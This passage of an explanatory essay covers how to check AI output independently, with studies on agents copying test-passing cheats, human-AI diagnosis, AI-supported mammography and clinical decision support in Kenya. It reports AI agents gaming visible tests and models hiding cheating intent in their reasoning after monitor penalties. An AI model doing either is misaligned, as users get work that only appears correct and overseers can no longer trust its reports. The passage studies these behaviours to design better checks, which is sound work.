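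Vaid's setting was unusually favourable to cheating, because honest work always failed and a teammate's cheat showed a method that passed. Part of the effect may come from agents learning the method rather than feeling free to use it, although the effect of the labels shows that approval also mattered. Cheating didn't always spread. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated on one problem, compared with 2 percent of the others. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid also cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied such cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so a client shouldn't assume that one company's models will always resist copying them.

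### Does a second AI make an effort?

Careless technicians in Pesendorfer and Wolinsky's market skip the tests to avoid the cost. An AI model has no other customers waiting and loses no money by working carefully, but its developer trained it to produce whatever earned a reward, and its user tells it what counts as success. If the developer didn't reward careful checking and the user doesn't count it as part of success, a client has little reason to expect it.

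Vaid's experiments show how much instructions can matter. When single agents with an empty record were also told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated. Among agents that worked in teams, also with an empty record, and were not told this, only 4 of 68 cheated. The added instruction covered only what the system would approve, and many agents that received it delivered that instead of what the user wanted.

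The reviewer that approved only one of the 172 cheats was also gpt-5.6-luna. The model could recognise cheats when asked to judge code, yet it still wrote them when its job was to get code accepted. The Indian doctors who worked in both public and private clinics likewise did different work with the same knowledge. This result qualifies the finding that models are bad at checking themselves. Models can catch cheating by copies of themselves if it is visible in the code and the instructions forbid it, but they judge their own unintended mistakes to be correct.

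If a developer rewarded a checker for agreeing with other models' verdicts, the checker could do well by learning the popular answer, like the technician who blames the battery without opening the laptop. Training the first model to satisfy the checker is also risky. Vaid describes earlier research in which penalizing models for cheating that a monitor detected led them to keep cheating while hiding their intention in their written reasoning.

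Careful checking also takes time. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, chose a fast model for a tool that checks clinicians' decisions, because advice that arrived after the decision was of little use. A slower model might have been better at spotting errors but still caught fewer of them in practice.

### Pairing people with AI

If models tend to make the same mistakes, a person may be better at catching a model's errors than another model would be. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, compared 40,762 sets of diagnoses by doctors with those of five language models on 2,133 written cases. Each model listed five possible diagnoses. When a model's list left out the correct diagnosis, an individual doctor named it in 30 to 38 percent of cases, depending on the model, and when the doctor missed it, the models listed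 it in 31 to 51 percent.

A doctor and a model were also less likely than two models to put the same wrong diagnosis first. As a result, adding one doctor improved every model's results, even though four of the five models did better than the average doctor. The models dated from about 2024, and stronger ones probably miss fewer diagnoses that a doctor would catch. The website that supplied the cases may have chosen them for their educational value, so the gain could be smaller with ordinary patients.

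Results also depend on how the person and the AI work together. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared two arrangements using more than 41,000 human decisions from ten datasets, on subjects from skin cancer to fake videos. In the first, a person saw the AI's answer and then decided. In the second, the person and the AI answered separately, and a second person, who saw neither answer, settled any disagreement. The second arrangement gave better results in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points.

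The two arrangements differ only where the person and the AI disagree, which happened in about a third of cases. The table applies the researchers' average rates to 100 cases.

| Initial answers | Cases | Right if the person sees the AI's answer | Right if a second person decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, person wrong | 21 | 7.1 | 14.9 |
| AI wrong, person right | 13 | 10.4 | 6.1 |
| Total | 34 | 17.5 | 21.0 |

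People who saw the AI's answer usually kept their own, which protected them from bad advice but also made them miss good advice. A second person corrected twice as many of the first person's errors, but also overturned more right answers. At these rates, the second person is the better choice if the AI is right in more than 47 percent of disagreements. When the AI was wrong, the second person sided with it slightly more often than not, presumably because those cases were hard for people too.

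The second person adds to the cost, since between 22 and 49 percent of cases needed one. But with so few cases to settle, this could be the most experienced person available. Berger and colleagues calculated the results by combining answers people had already given, so a live trial might turn out differently. The method also fails when people have little to contribute. It did worse than AI advice with explanations in three comparisons. All three involved spotting fake hotel reviews, a task in which people on their own were right 51 percent of the time.

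*Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) found that AI advice misled some doctors who had been right, although it helped most with the rarest diseases. AI advice doesn't necessarily lead people to make the same mistakes. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), a cancer diagnosis experiment, people who had AI help while diagnosing made less similar mistakes than people without it. Groups without AI voted correctly 70.5 percent of the time, compared with the 75.6 percent expected if their errors had been independent.

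### AI in breast screening

The largest trial of AI as a partner for experts is MASAI, in Sweden, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary screening with two radiologists or to screening with AI support. In the AI-supported group, the AI scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist read those with lower scores, and two read the rest. The AI therefore mostly replaced the second reader, but it did not give a blind second opinion, because radiologists could see what it had marked.

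*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026) reports the trial's final results. The main measure was interval cancers, which are cancers found between a clear screening and the next one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial was designed to show only that AI support was no more than 20 percent worse, and it narrowly did so. Screening caught 80.5 percent of cancers with AI support and 73.8 percent without, with no increase in false alarms. According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper, AI support reduced radiologists' reading work by 44 percent, and screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0.

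These figures imply that AI support found about 75 more cancers at screening, but only about 11 fewer appeared in the interval afterwards. The rest would presumably have come to light at a later screening, or never. The position paper reports that most of the extra cancers were small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes, and describes this as a sign of real benefit. Later screening rounds could test that, because if the AI merely finds cancers earlier, radiologists should find fewer next time.

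A more accurate AI does not always catch more of what another reader misses. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5 percent of the cancers that radiologists had already found at screening, up from 87.1 percent with the older version. Both versions gave that score to only about 45 percent of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a negative screening and before the next one.

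A high score also helps only if the AI marks the right spot. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* examined 46 interval cancers and found that the AI had marked the right spot in 16 and a wrong one in 11. Radiologists who looked again judged that 19 of the 46 had not been visible at all.

Alternatively, the AI can read independently. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a group discussion even if neither radiologist had been suspicious. This arrangement did better than conventional reading but saves less work than MASAI's, because two people still read every mammogram.

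### AI advice in Kenyan clinics

Penda's tool, AI Consult, reads a clinician's notes as the visit proceeds and shows a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal appears as a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge, but the clinician still makes the decision. The tool's instructions include a summary of the relevant guidelines, so it has some information that the clinician may lack or forget.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without the AI tool across 39,849 patient visits. Independent doctors who read a sample of the notes found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors in the group with AI. By the study's figures, that group had about 29 diagnostic errors per 100 visits, compared with about 35 in the group without it. OpenAI, which made the underlying model, ran the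 study with Penda.

The tool also seems to have had a sentinel effect. Among clinicians who had it, the share of visits whose first signal was red fell from 45 to 35 percent over the study, so they were avoiding some problems before the tool pointed them out. Some of this drop may only reflect better record-keeping, since missing vital signs also triggered a red signal. The same doubt applies to the main result, because the doctors judged care from notes that the tool had helped to improve. When an OpenAI model graded the visits, the measured benefit was larger, at 22 percent fewer treatment errors, possibly because the model was biased toward notes that a related model had influenced.

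A later randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), measured outcomes for 9,691 patients of 103 clinicians. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with AI, but the result was compatible with a small increase. Experts again rated the diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group more highly.

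Most patients in these clinics recover whatever the clinician does, so it is hard to detect whether better decisions improve their health. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* estimates that a trial might need more than 100,000 patients to show a modest effect on hospital admissions or deaths.

The trial also showed that the AI was much better at raising valid objections than at getting clinicians to act on them, so much of the benefit was lost. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice safe and appropriate in 918 of them, and unsafe or inappropriate in 42. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 195 cases and partly in 573. The experts judged the clinician's decision to follow or ignore the advice unjustified in 716. These numbers cover only the cases in which the AI objected, so they don't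 show how many errors the clinician and the AI both missed.

### Building a check that stays independent

People and models both change their answers when they see someone else's, so the client should collect all the answers before sharing any. She can still share them afterwards to settle a disagreement. With AI agents, she should also start the checker in a new session without access to the team's record. Vaid recommends that a shared system label work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, so that agents don't copy cheats labelled as accepted.

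The client can measure how carefully the checker works by planting answers that she already knows to be right or wrong. If a checker passes one error in ten without looking, there is a 96 percent chance that it will pass at least one of 30 planted errors. She needs to plant right answers as well, because a checker that rejects everything would catch every planted error. The errors should be ones that the first model actually made, because invented errors are probably easier to spot and would make the checker look better than it is.

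To find out how often the two models agree on a real mistake, which planted answers don't show, somebody has to check a random sample of the answers on which they agreed, using information that neither model had. If a person checks 200 such answers and finds no errors, the true error rate among agreed answers is probably below 1.5 percent. Disagreements already attract attention, though clients will be tempted to spend this effort on them.

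With several checkers, the same records show which ones tend to be wrong together. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* proposes giving less weight to agreement among judges whose errors are correlated. It found that errors were about as correlated between judges from different providers as between judges from the same one, so knowing which company made each judge is a poor substitute for these records.

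The client also has to decide how readily the checker should object. Penda's early version raised red alerts whenever a patient's history was incomplete. The objections were reasonable, and a stricter checker flags more errors, but clinicians could not have acted on all the alerts without changing how they worked, and people who see too many alerts begin to ignore them. Penda therefore made the rule more lenient by rewriting the instructions and adding examples.
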